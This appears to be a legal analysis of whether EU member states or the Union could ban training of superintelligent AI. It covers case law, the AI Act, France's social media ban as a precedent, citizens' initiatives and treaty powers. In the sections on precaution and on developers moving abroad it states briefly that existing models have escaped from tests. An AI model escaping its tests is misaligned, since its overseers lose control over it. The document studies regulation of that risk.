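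Sweden had defended a ban more successfully three years earlier, in *Toolex*. It had banned the industrial use of trichloroethylene, a solvent suspected of causing cancer, but exempted companies that had no safer alternative and kept looking for one. The Court upheld the ban, partly because researchers found it difficult to establish the level at which exposure became dangerous.

A developer would argue that superintelligence is the kind of hypothetical risk that the Danish judgment rules out as grounds for a ban. The government could answer that clause A also restricts very large training runs, which are real, and that existing models have escaped from tests. Recital 110 of the AI Act counted against a derogation, but it helps the government here. EU legislators listed the risk there themselves, so a developer would struggle to dismiss it as hypothetical.

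The state would still need to justify the threshold of 10^27 operations. *Toolex* suggests that it does not have to prove exactly where the danger begins, but a number chosen by politicians would look arbitrary. An independent scientific body should explain the threshold and review it as training methods improve. The state should also exempt any developer that can show its project is safe. A ban with this exemption would fit the conditional wording of the Statement on Superintelligence better than a permanent ban would.

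With these additions, precaution could probably justify restricting the largest training runs. The part of clause A that covers a model "of any size" would be much harder to justify, because a student project can hardly pose the same danger, whatever its author hopes to create.

#### Developers who move abroad

A ban must also be suitable for its aim, which is hard to show when developers can train elsewhere. If the aim is to prevent a worldwide loss of control, a Belgian ban that only moves a training run from Liège to Aachen, in Germany, achieves almost nothing. It might even increase the risk if the new location had weaker safety rules.

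*Omega* avoided this difficulty because of how the Court understood the ban's aim. The Bonn authorities wanted to stop an affront to human dignity in Germany, and the ban achieved that even if players drove to another country. A government could similarly say that it aims to prevent dangerous training on its own territory, where an accident or the theft of a model would first involve its own companies, networks and police. That aim is legitimate, and a ban would contribute to it. But if the ministers who introduced the bill had told parliament that it would save humanity, a court would notice that this was not the aim the government was now defending.

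The Court does not usually require a measure to remove a risk entirely. A ban that reduces the number of places where people attempt dangerous training helps somewhat, particularly if the country has large data centres. The case would be stronger if several states passed the same ban or if the ban implemented an international agreement. A state with no laboratories capable of attempting such training would struggle to show that its ban had any effect.

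Clause A on its own also has a consistency problem, because people could still buy access to equally powerful models from abroad. The government can reply that the AI Act requires it to allow those sales, and that training has its own dangers, as the escapes during testing showed. That reply should be enough to defend clause A, but subsidising companies that use the same models would undermine it.

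### The freedoms of science and business

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law. A training ban would probably fall within that scope, because a state that restricts free movement has to justify the restriction under EU law. Article 13 protects scientific research and academic freedom, and Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if it respects their essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate.

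A developer that lost its free-movement case would be unlikely to win under Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers the freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* in 2013, the Court held that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways in the public interest.

A ban's effect on research deserves more attention because a national law can fail under Article 13, which protects academic freedom. In 2020 the Court ruled against a Hungarian law that had pushed the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. The law required foreign universities to teach in their home country and to operate under an agreement between that country's government and Hungary's. The Court found that it violated academic freedom, the freedom to conduct a business and the rules on establishment.

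Hungary's law restricted universities regardless of what they taught, whereas the compute limit in clause A affects a small number of very expensive experiments. Researchers could still study the theory, test smaller models and work on safety, so the limit probably leaves the essence of the freedom intact. The ban on aims is more vulnerable because it could make a small university experiment a crime based on the question behind it. Researchers also wouldn't know which projects a prosecutor would regard as an attempt at superintelligence. The drafter should limit the ban on aims to projects above a lower compute threshold and let researchers ask an authority for a ruling in advance.

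A national constitution may protect research more strongly than EU law does. Germany's Basic Law guarantees freedom of research and gives lawmakers no express power to restrict it, so a German ban would have to protect another constitutional value, such as human life. A national constitutional court may also rule on the ban long before the EU courts do, as happened with France's social media ban.

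### France's ban on social media for minors

Several member states have recently tried to ban a technology in a field that EU law fully harmonises. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets common duties for online platforms, including a duty to protect minors. Under its preamble, member states should not add national requirements on the same matters, and recital 1 of the AI Act is similar.

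#### What France notified

*What France's Under-15 Social Media Ban Means for Europe* (Galissaire, 2026) traces the French bill through parliament. Laure Miller, a member of the National Assembly, introduced it in November 2025. It required social media companies to refuse users under 15, imposed a night-time curfew on everyone under 18 and set fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, which advises on bills, warned that these duties could conflict with the DSA. Miller then rewrote the bill to prohibit minors from using social media instead of requiring companies to exclude them.

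The Commission's first reaction was encouraging. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said France had "the right to establish a digital age for their citizens", although the EU would be responsible for enforcement, according to New Vision's *France has right to ban social media for under-15s, EU says* (2026).

The Senate preferred a narrower ban that barred under-15s from services on a government blacklist and let them use others with their parents' consent. France notified this text on 9 April. In the notification, which appears in Czech in the European Commission's *Právní předpisy zaměřené na ochranu nezletilých před riziky* (2026), France compared the ban to age limits on alcohol and tobacco. It assigned its media regulator, Arcom, to supervise platforms based in France or outside the EU.

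#### How the Commission answered

Businesses can also use the standstill to object. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, told the Commission that the French bill overlapped with the DSA and interfered with freedom of expression. It asked for a detailed opinion and for France to pause the bill while the EU worked on its own rules.

The Commission issued a detailed opinion on 6 July, which extended the standstill to 10 August. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU opinion on French social-media law separates age rules, platform obligations*, reports that the Commission did not object to the age limit of 15 itself. France could regulate access but not create separate national duties on age checks or parental consent. According to Galissaire, the formal objection was to Arcom's enforcement role, which would duplicate the DSA's system of supervision. The Commission also commented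 that a ban aimed at minors might in practice force platforms to check ages.

A government might try to avoid the AI Act's rules for providers by applying a superintelligence ban to their customers, investors or electricity suppliers instead. Judging by that comment, the Commission would probably still look at how the law affects providers, even if it formally binds only others.

#### What the French parliament passed

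On 21 July the two chambers agreed on a blanket ban for under-15s. The final text named no enforcement authority and no penalty for platforms. It also dropped the blacklist, although the Commission had not found it incompatible with EU law. According to a Sénat report on the negotiations, a detailed system might conflict with EU law, while a general ban might be disproportionate under the French constitution. The government and the National Assembly gave priority to avoiding a conflict with EU law because they wanted to prevent further delay.

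France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, struck down the general ban before it took effect, in *Décision n° 2026-911 DC*, published on 14 August 2026. The court accepted that protecting children could justify limits on access to social media. But the ban covered services that nobody had shown to be dangerous, regardless of their features or safeguards, and parents could not lift it for their own child. The law also implied that adults would have to prove their age, yet it set no privacy safeguards. The court relied on freedom of expression and privacy under the French constitution and did not rule on EU law.

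Even if the ban had survived, platforms could have challenged it under *CIA Security*. France had notified a blacklist with parental consent but then passed a blanket ban, which arguably required a new notification.

Clause A has a similar weakness, because it covers every model above a threshold, even those nobody has shown to be dangerous. The exemption for safe projects would help defend the ban in a national constitutional court as well as at the EU Court of Justice. A government should not remove such details just to make a bill look less like the EU law it might conflict with.

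France tried again on 14 September. Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux* reports that the new draft lets children aged 13 to 15 use social media with their parents' permission. It also limits the ban to platforms that may endanger minors, for example through endless scrolling.

### How the EU Kids Act followed

The Commission was preparing its own law while it examined the French bill. On 12 May its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said a minimum age could "no longer be ignored" and pointed to Denmark and nine other states that wanted bans, according to Arab News' *EU considering social media ‘delay’ for children* (2026). She had already asked an expert panel for advice. Euronews (2026) reported that her timetable could put the Commission ahead of the French law, which France expected to apply from September.

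The panel recommended a social media ban for under-13s in July. *Macron asks Brussels for an under-15s social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 8 September that President Emmanuel Macron had asked von der Leyen for an EU-wide ban for under-15s after the French court's decision. On 17 September, the Commission presented the EU Kids Act, which was a compromise between the two ages. Under-13s could not have accounts, and children between 13 and 15 could use only restricted accounts linked to a parent's, for at most an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

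On 29 October the Commission then used the proposal to postpone for twelve months any notified national drafts that overlapped with the new rules, according to The New Indian Express' *EU hits pause on country-level social media bans for children* (2026). News.at's *Social-Media-Verbot vorerst auf Eis gelegt* (2026) reports that Austria, which had planned to ban social media for under-14s, must now wait until the end of July 2027 or risk infringement proceedings, and that the delay also affects Spain, Poland, Denmark and Slovenia. France was not expected to be blocked, because it had notified its draft before the EU proposal, and Greece had already passed its rules.

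#### National bans as pressure on Brussels

Galissaire credits France with pushing von der Leyen to act by starting a national law and persuading most other EU countries to follow. The order of events fits this account, but von der Leyen might have acted anyway, since Australia had introduced a ban in December 2025 and the idea was popular well beyond France. The French ban's legality seems to have mattered little, since the Commission presented its proposal five weeks after the French court struck the ban down.

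National bans seem to have put pressure on the Commission because there were many of them and they differed. It feared that age limits would vary from country to country across the EU market, and that states with their own rules would be slow to agree on common ones. One country's ban on superintelligence would create much less pressure, especially if nobody had planned to train such a model there. Similar bills in five or six countries with large data centres would be harder for the Commission to ignore.

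Pressure can also produce a weaker law than its supporters wanted. France had asked for an age limit of 15, but the Commission proposed 13 with exceptions, and its proposal froze stricter plans in other countries. If the Commission responded to a national ban on superintelligence by proposing a licence for large training runs, that proposal could freeze other countries' bans for a year, and the licence could replace them permanently once adopted. A state that wants its own ban should therefore notify it before the Commission presents a proposal.

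A training ban has better legal prospects than a social media ban, because the AI Act excludes much pre-release research from its scope, while the DSA already governs the platforms that age limits are meant to control. Its political prospects are worse. Ten governments wanted a social media ban and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, supported some form of one, whereas no EU government is known to have proposed a ban on superintelligence. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced talks with American laboratories about the risks. But she called for slower development rather than a prohibition, and Soares and Jahangir report that she presented the AI Act as a crucial part of the answer.

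### How a challenge would reach the courts

The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that it believes has broken EU law. It first sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion with a deadline for compliance. It can then take the state to the Court of Justice. If the Court finds an infringement, the state must end it or risk a fine in a second case. A detailed opinion during the standstill would show the state the Commission's arguments early.

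These proceedings often take years, but the Court can order a state to suspend a law in the meantime. In 2021, Poland ignored such an order to stop mining coal at Turów, and the Court ordered it to pay €500,000 a day. An order against a training ban would be less certain, because the Commission would have to show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. Lost profits do not usually qualify, and the government would argue that an uncontrolled model could do far more damage than a delayed training run.

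No company can force the Commission to act, so a developer would probably sue in a national court. It should not have to break the ban first, because the Court held in *Unibet* (2007) that people must have some way to challenge a national law under EU law without exposing themselves to penalties. The dispute could also begin between private companies, as the olive oil case did. If a developer cancelled a data-centre contract because of the ban, the data centre's owner could sue for payment and argue that the ban was unenforceable.

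The national court could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 2(8) of the AI Act and whether the treaty freedoms allow the ban. If the answer is unclear, as it is here, a court of last instance normally has to ask. The national court would then apply the answer to the case. The Court of Justice now typically takes about a year and a half to answer, but the whole dispute can last much longer. A decade passed between Bonn's order against Omega and the Court of Justice's judgment.

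The national court can suspend the ban while it waits for the Court of Justice to rule. If the ban turns out to be a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, the developer can also claim damages from the state. These might be large if the developer had to abandon an expensive training project. A government that had notified the bill, published a risk assessment and relied on a reasonable reading of Article 2(8) would have a good defence to the damages claim, even if the ban were found unlawful.

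Companies might never challenge a ban in a state without large AI developers, since a company normally has to show that the ban affects it. The Commission could still bring a case, because it does not have to show that anyone has lost business.

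## Getting a ban from the Union

EU legislators could avoid most of the legal difficulties that a national parliament faces. They can amend the research exclusion in Article 2(8) and forbid sales as well as training. Their ban would also apply in all 27 member states, so a developer could not escape it by moving from Belgium to Germany. But neither a national government nor the European Parliament can put such a law to a vote by itself.

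### Who can propose a ban

Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may adopt legislative acts only on a proposal from the Commission, unless the treaties provide otherwise. So even if every government and every MEP wanted a Union ban, they could not vote on one until the Commission proposed it. The Commission also writes the first draft and chooses the legal basis, and it can usually withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted on it.

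The treaties make an exception for criminal justice. Under Article 76 TFEU, a quarter of the member states, currently seven, can propose EU laws in that field. Seven governments could not yet use this power to propose a directive that makes developing superintelligence a crime. Article 83 TFEU lists the crimes that the EU may define, such as terrorism, human trafficking and computer crime, and training an AI model is not among them. The Council can extend the list only unanimously and with Parliament's consent. Article 83 also allows criminal penalties where they are essential to enforce EU rules in a harmonised field, so seven governments could propose prison sentences for breaking a Union ban, but only once the ban existed.

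### Ways to press the Commission

Parliament, the Council and the public can each ask the Commission for a proposal. The AI Act also requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year.

| Route | Support needed | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request by Parliament (Article 225 TFEU) | 361 of the 720 MEPs | Make a proposal or give reasons for not doing so |
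| Request by the Council (Article 241 TFEU) | 14 of the 27 governments | Make a proposal or give reasons for not doing so |
| Citizens' initiative | One million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven member states | Meet the organisers and give a reasoned reply within six months |
| Yearly review (Article 112 of the AI Act) | None | Assess the list and report to Parliament and the Council |

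#### Parliament and the Council

A request from Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so abstentions and absences count against it. The 405 MEPs who voted for November's resolution on AI oversight would have been enough, but they are not known to have asked for a ban. The Commission agreed with Parliament in 2010 to respond to requests within three months, and either to propose a law within about a year or to explain in detail why not. Von der Leyen promised in 2019 to answer such requests with legislation, as long as it respected principles such as proportionality.

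Parliament has already used this power on AI. In October 2020 it asked for a law on who pays when AI causes harm, and the Commission responded in 2022 by proposing a directive. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and Parliament could not make it continue.

The Council can make a request by simple majority, which is much easier to reach than the qualified majority it needs to pass most laws. In 2019, for example, it asked the Commission to study new techniques for editing plant genes and, if appropriate, to propose a law. The Commission completed the study in 2021 and proposed a law in 2023. A government that wants a ban on superintelligence could likewise ask for a study first, which 13 other governments might support even if they were undecided about a ban.

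#### Citizens' initiatives

Citizens can ask for a law too. A group of at least seven EU citizens living in seven different member states registers an initiative with the Commission. The group then has six months to start collecting signatures and a year to finish. Each country's minimum number of signatures depends on its seats in Parliament and ranges from 4,320 in Malta to 69,120 in Germany. The Commission then "may decide to propose a legal act", according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Registering your European citizens' initiative*.

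Few initiatives get that far. One against publishers that shut down video games people have paid for was only the 14th to succeed since the system began in 2012. It collected about 1.45 million signatures, according to citizens-initiative.eu's *Ongoing ECIs*, and the European Commission counted 1.29 million of them as valid. Organisers of an initiative on superintelligence would therefore need to collect far more than a million. Some other initiatives on the same list ended with fewer than 10,000 signatures.

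No initiative on superintelligence is known to have been registered by mid-November 2026. The European Commission registered the closest one, "Creation of a European Digital Space (.IA) for Sovereign AI Governance", on 6 October, but its title suggests a different aim.

The Commission checks whether a European citizens' initiative meets the legal requirements before registering it, and can refuse. *Commission concludes eligibility checks for two European citizens' initiatives* (European Commission, 2026) announced on 22 July that the Commission had registered an initiative against compulsory digital identity and age checks but refused the "Save Europe Act". Alemanno (2026) describes the refused initiative as a call for the "remigration" of wide categories of non-European migrants. A request for a ban on superintelligence should pass, because the Commission can refuse for lack of competence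 only if the proposed law is manifestly outside its powers. The organisers should still name Article 114 TFEU as the legal basis and explain how the ban would serve the internal market.

#### What the replies have been worth

The Commission has often responded to requests for a ban with other measures. In 2017 more than a million people asked it to prohibit the weedkiller glyphosate. It declined, renewed the approval for five years, and proposed a law that made the safety studies behind such approvals more transparent. In 2023 it responded to an initiative against animal testing by promising a roadmap for phasing out animal tests on chemicals, which it presented on 1 June 2026. If campaigners asked for a ban on superintelligence, the Commission could likewise offer a study of how to evaluate models instead.

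The organisers of a European citizens' initiative could not get a court to order the Commission to propose a law. One of Us, an initiative with 1.7 million supporters, asked the EU to stop funding activities that destroy human embryos. The Commission refused in 2014 and the organisers sued. In *Puppinck* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a successful initiative invites the Commission to propose a law but does not oblige it to do so. The Court compared initiatives with requests from Parliament and the Council under Articles 225 and 241 TFEU, which the Commission may also decline if it gives reasons.

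The courts have been stricter about registration. The EESC, an EU advisory body, notes that the courts made the Commission revise its decisions on the initiatives Stop TTIP and Minority SafePack. But winning registration in court can achieve little. In 2013 the Commission refused to register Minority SafePack, which sought better protection for national minorities. It lost in court in 2017 and registered most of the initiative, which then collected more than a million signatures. In 2021 the Commission decided that no new law was necessary, and this time the courts upheld its decision.

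#### The yearly review in the AI Act

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk uses. It must send its findings to Parliament and the Council and, "if necessary", propose amendments. The Commission decides whether an amendment is necessary, so it does not have to propose one under this review either.

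The review is still useful to a government because it happens without anyone having to gather votes, and because the Commission must take account of the findings of the other institutions and the AI Board. Each member state has a representative on the Board. According to Uuk, the Board reviewed recent technological developments at its November meeting and should next meet in early March 2027. A government could use that meeting to ask the Commission to cover superintelligence in its next assessment, and the Commission's answer would at least put its reasons on record.

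#### Adding a ban to an open proposal

Parliament and the Council can add a ban to a suitable proposal that the Commission has already made, as they did in 2026 when they added the prohibition on AI-generated intimate images to the digital omnibus. This is probably the quickest way to a Union ban. But if the Commission opposes an amendment, the Council generally has to be unanimous to adopt it, except in the final negotiations with Parliament. The Commission may also withdraw a proposal if amendments would defeat its purpose, as the Court of Justice accepted in *Council v Commission* (2015).

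The Cloud and AI Development Act would therefore be a poor choice for an amendment prohibiting the largest training runs, because the prohibition would work against the Act's aim of tripling the EU's computing capacity. A future proposal to revise the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would be much more suitable.

### Why a full legislative act is necessary

The Commission can update the list of high-risk uses and the 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It has no such power over Article 5, and legislators could hardly give it one. Under Article 290 TFEU, a delegated act may change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. In 2012 the Court annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices and serious interference with people's rights, which only the legislature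 could authorise. A prohibition that closed down a line of research and business would be at least as essential as those rules.

Adding a tenth item to Article 5 would not be enough to stop development, because Article 2(8) would still exclude the research that comes before release. A Union ban would fit better in the chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces, in words such as these:

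> 1. No one may train in the Union a general-purpose AI model above the threshold in Annex X, unless the AI Office has found that the model can be kept under human control.
> 2. No one may place on the Union market, put into service or use in the Union a model trained without such a finding, wherever the training took place.
> 3. Article 2(8) does not apply to this article.

The first paragraph makes the ban conditional, like the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. The second applies to American and Chinese developers, whom the EU cannot stop from training at home but can keep out of its market. The third is needed because a court might otherwise treat the training as excluded research.

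Member states are probably free to impose their own bans on training, and paragraph 3 would also end most of that freedom. If legislators then set the threshold too high, a state that wanted a stricter limit would have to seek a derogation.

### What the tobacco cases say about Article 114

The treaties do not give the EU a general power to protect people from dangerous technology. The obvious legal basis for a Union ban is Article 114 TFEU, the basis for most of the AI Act, but a law adopted under it must genuinely improve the conditions for the internal market. Two rulings on tobacco show the limits of this power.

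In 1998 the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany, which the other governments had outvoted, asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive and won in 2000. The Court accepted that a ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines might help the internal market, since differing national rules could stop magazines from crossing borders. But the directive also banned advertisements in cinemas and on posters, ashtrays and café parasols, which did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it. The Court said that differences between national laws and an abstract risk of obstacles to trade were not enough to justify using Article 114, since otherwise the EU could use it to regulate almost anything.

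In 2004, in *Swedish Match* and *Arnold André*, the Court upheld a ban on selling tobacco for oral use, such as Swedish snus, everywhere in the EU except Sweden. When the EU first banned it in 1992, three member states had already done so, and more national bans were likely because the product was new to most markets and attractive to young people. The Court held that EU legislators could remove the differences between national laws by banning the product altogether. Health could be a decisive reason for the ban, as long as the law also dealt with real or likely obstacles to trade.

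Under the second ruling, a law can help a market by closing it, though the first ruling might suggest otherwise. The outcome depended on whether states were already regulating a tradable product in different ways, or probably would.

A Union ban on selling and using superintelligence (clauses C and D of the example bill) resembles the snus ban. Access to a model crosses borders more easily than snus, and the existing prohibitions in Article 5 rest mostly on Article 114. The Court allows laws that prevent future obstacles to trade if those obstacles are likely. This weakens the objection that no trade needs protection because nobody sells superintelligence yet.

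### Whether Article 114 can support a ban on research

Clause A is harder to base on Article 114, because a model that its developer trains, studies and deletes never reaches the market. An opponent would compare it with the ban on tobacco advertising on café parasols, because clause A would also restrict an activity without helping anyone trade.

The EU has regulated research under Article 114 before. Its 2010 directive on animals in science requires official authorisation for experiments, including those in basic research, and prohibits the use of great apes except in extreme circumstances. According to its preamble, differences between national rules on laboratories could obstruct trade in products whose development involves animal experiments. The same reasoning would support a common rule on large training runs, since differences between national rules on training could obstruct trade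 in AI products.

EU cosmetics law comes closer still to the draft article above. It forbids companies to test cosmetics on animals in the EU, or to sell cosmetics there that were tested on animals elsewhere to meet EU requirements. The sales ban stops companies from gaining an advantage by moving their laboratories abroad, and it connects the testing ban to trade. France challenged these rules, but the Court dismissed the case on a procedural ground in 2005.

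These precedents suggest that Article 114 could support a ban on training models for the market, particularly if paired with a ban on selling them. Without an EU-wide ban, companies allowed to train a model in one member state would compete with companies forbidden to do so in another, and data centres could not offer the same service across the EU. The Court requires such distortions of competition to be appreciable, but a ban on the industry's most expensive projects would probably meet that test.

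The link to trade is weak for purely scientific training. Legislators could argue that a ban has to include such training because a laboratory can call a run scientific and later decide to sell the model. The Court often accepts practical reasons of this kind, and the animal directive also covers basic research. Still, a court might remove scientific training from a Union ban, although it is the part that a national ban can most safely cover.

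#### Whether national bans would help

Differing national bans would make a Union ban easier to defend. In the snus case, three national bans were enough to show a real problem. The EU was able to adopt the AI Act when states had only begun to explore their own rules, but that law was meant to open a market. For a prohibition, a court would want better evidence than a few motions in national parliaments, which are about all there is as of early December 2026.

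The AI Act affects which national bans could provide this evidence. States may not ban the release of models, so their laws are unlikely to differ on release for long. They can probably ban at least some training, so differences would arise there, and training is also where the case for using Article 114 needs the most support. If three or four states with large data centres passed clause A with different thresholds, such as 10^26 in one and 10^27 in another, the Commission would have much of the justification it needs for a common rule, though that rule could be a licence rather than a ban.

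An international agreement could serve the same purpose. In 2016 the Court upheld the EU's ban on menthol cigarettes against a challenge from Poland. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention recommended restrictions on flavourings but left countries a wide choice of measures, and the Court accepted that member states would probably have chosen different ones. A loosely worded treaty on superintelligence would create a similar prospect of diverging national rules.

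### The cost of Article 352

If Article 114 cannot support a ban, Article 352 TFEU offers a reserve power. It lets the EU act when this is necessary to achieve a treaty objective but the treaties do not provide the powers to do so. Protecting people's security and well-being might be such an objective.

Article 352 requires the Council to act unanimously, so a single government with a promising AI company could block the ban. Supporters might have to win its vote with exemptions that other countries would then demand too. Parliament can approve or reject the text but cannot amend it. The German government may not vote in favour until a German law has authorised it to, a condition that followed from a 2009 Constitutional Court judgment. The Commission would still have to propose the ban, because Article 352 preserves its right of initiative.

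The EU also may not use Article 352 to harmonise national laws where the treaties rule this out, as they do for civil protection and most of health policy. A ban presented mainly as disaster prevention could fail for that reason. Supporters would do better to draft a ban that fits Article 114, even if that means leaving out training that will never lead to a product, and let member states prohibit the rest.

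### The Commission's position

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has given no sign that she wants a ban. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, she told MEPs that if the people building self-improving models thought it was time to slow down, the EU should think so too. She was adopting an argument that AI companies had made four days earlier. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces her phrase "pace the frontier" to a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had asked competing laboratories to slow down and accept outside evaluators. Von der Leyen also announced talks with companies, but she did not name them or give a date.

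The speech set out priorities. The treaties do not require it, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes. But the accompanying list of initiatives shows what the Commission intended to do. On frontier AI, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists talks with the main laboratories on supporting "ongoing industry efforts" and work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning. For social media, by contrast, the same document announces a legislative proposal, the EU Kids Act.

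MEPs had mixed reactions. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This is a fair objection to a ban that covers only training in the EU, but a weaker one to a ban on sales, which would affect any developer that wanted European customers.

People outside Parliament were divided as well. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she was not thrilled to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Uuk welcomed the speech's directness about the risks but thought Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and a credible answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control. A conditional ban would be one such answer.

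#### The advisers' statement

Two groups that advise the Commission, its Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics group, have since gone further than von der Leyen but have not asked for a ban. On 16 November, they published *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). The Commission called a joint statement by the two groups unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

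The advisers say that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that the EU should not weaken its existing laws. They want the pace of development and deployment to depend on risk, so low-risk applications can advance quickly while highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones face stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that build it.

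Supporters of a ban can cite the advisers' description of safety and security as "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". If safety is a prerequisite for development, nobody should build a system before showing that it can be controlled, which is close to the condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. But the advisers expect the EU to secure these prerequisites mainly by enforcing the AI Act and its other laws. The Commission could accept everything in the summary of their statement without proposing a new prohibition.

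#### Since the speech

On 13 November, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the agenda as "competitiveness first". The leaders also discussed safety, and António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said they would return to AI in February 2027 (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026).

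Von der Leyen used the Dublin meeting to promote seven AI "gigafactories", large data centres that would help European companies develop models, with about €30 billion in funding. The Commission has planned around 100,000 advanced chips for each. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second, one site could pass the example bill's threshold of 10^27 operations in just under four months. If the Commission proposed a ban with that threshold, it would prohibit the largest projects that the data centres it is promoting could run.

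An EU envoy has since added to the pressure for speed by saying that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 30 November 2026).

Even safety advocates in Brussels are mostly asking for measures other than a ban. Uuk reports that three organisations, the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They asked for full enforcement of the AI Act, the capacity to check what companies say about their models, and support for an international stability board that Canada has proposed. Russell also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so he may regard enforcement as a first step. But the Commission has little reason to propose a ban while most of those who lobby it on AI safety ask for less.

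### Whether a member state can sign a treaty

A government that cannot get a ban from the Union might seek one through an international treaty, as Dassen proposed in the Netherlands, but EU law limits this route too.

Under Article 3(2) TFEU, only the Union may conclude an international agreement if the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The principle goes back to *ERTA*, a 1971 judgment about a European treaty on lorry drivers' working hours. The Community, as the EU then was, had already adopted its own rules on the subject. The Court held that member states could no longer, individually or together, take on obligations towards other countries that affected those rules. (The Commission, which had brought the case, still lost, because the negotiations had begun before the Community had the power to act.)

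The Union can have the sole right to negotiate a treaty even if the treaty does not contradict EU law. In 2014 the Court ruled that only the Union could negotiate a Council of Europe convention on broadcasters' rights, because EU rules already covered most of the area. This restriction prevents a state from promising other countries something that EU legislators might later want to change.

A treaty that prohibited the release or sale of superintelligence would affect the AI Act's rules on placing models on the market, so a member state could not sign it alone. A treaty limited to training that the Act excludes would probably not affect those rules, so a state could sign it alone. Most realistic treaties would cover both, and the Union and the member states would have to join them together, each for its own part, unless the Court found that EU rules already covered most of the subject.

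Treaties on weapons are different, because the EU has few common rules in that field. Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, although most member states reject it. Member states could also decide for themselves whether to join a treaty that prohibited only military superintelligence, since Article 2(3) excludes exclusively military AI from the AI Act. A treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as Dassen wants, would also have to cover civilian laboratories, and the AI Act is an obstacle to member states agreeing to that.

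#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up what CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* calls the first legally binding international treaty on governments' use of AI. The Commission signed it for the EU in September 2024, and the member states did not sign individually. Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU, signed for themselves.

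The convention requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for "a moratorium or ban", but not to adopt one. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is therefore more useful as an example of who signs an AI treaty than as a basis for banning superintelligence.

#### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

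Political declarations leave governments more freedom because they create no legal obligations. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories included von der Leyen, German chancellor Friedrich Merz and leaders from seven other EU member states.

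The call asks for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This last function comes closest to a ban, because an institution that can tell when a model has crossed a threshold could also check whether countries are keeping a promise not to cross it. But the signatories ask only that states meet once a threshold is crossed. France did not sign, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which followed on 9 November, refers to a common responsibility in "building advanced artificial intelligence" safely.

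If the initiative led to a binding treaty, Norway could decide for itself whether to sign, but Finland, the other founder, would probably need the Union to sign at least the parts on testing and releasing models. Norway has already agreed with Britain to explore joint work on international oversight of advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

EU law also limits what a member state may propose in an international organisation. In 2005 Sweden proposed adding PFOS, a toxic industrial chemical, to a worldwide treaty on pollutants while the EU was still working out a joint position. The Court ruled in 2010 that Sweden had broken its duty to cooperate sincerely with the EU, even though environmental policy is a shared competence. A government that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence should therefore seek a common EU position before it proposes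 a draft treaty at the UN. It may still argue for the ban in Brussels and try to persuade other member states.

#### How the Union would negotiate

The Commission normally recommends opening negotiations on a treaty, and the Council gives the Commission a mandate to negotiate. The Council later decides, usually by qualified majority, whether to conclude the treaty, and Parliament must consent in a field such as this one. Citizens can also ask for negotiations through a citizens' initiative, because the General Court held in the Stop TTIP case that an initiative may concern the steps towards an international agreement. A treaty that the Union concluded would bind all member states and take precedence over the AI Act.

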